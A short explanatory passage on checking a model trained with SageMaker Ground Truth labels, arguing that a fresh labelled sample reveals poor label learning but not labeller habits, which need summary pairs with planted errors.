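AWS strongly recommends testing the trained model on a random sample labelled with SageMaker Ground Truth before using it directly on new data. This would show whether the model had learned the labels badly, but it wouldn't expose habits the model had picked up from the labellers, since the new sample would contain the same habits. To detect those, the researcher needs pairs of summaries with planted errors, including some in which the longer summary contains the error.
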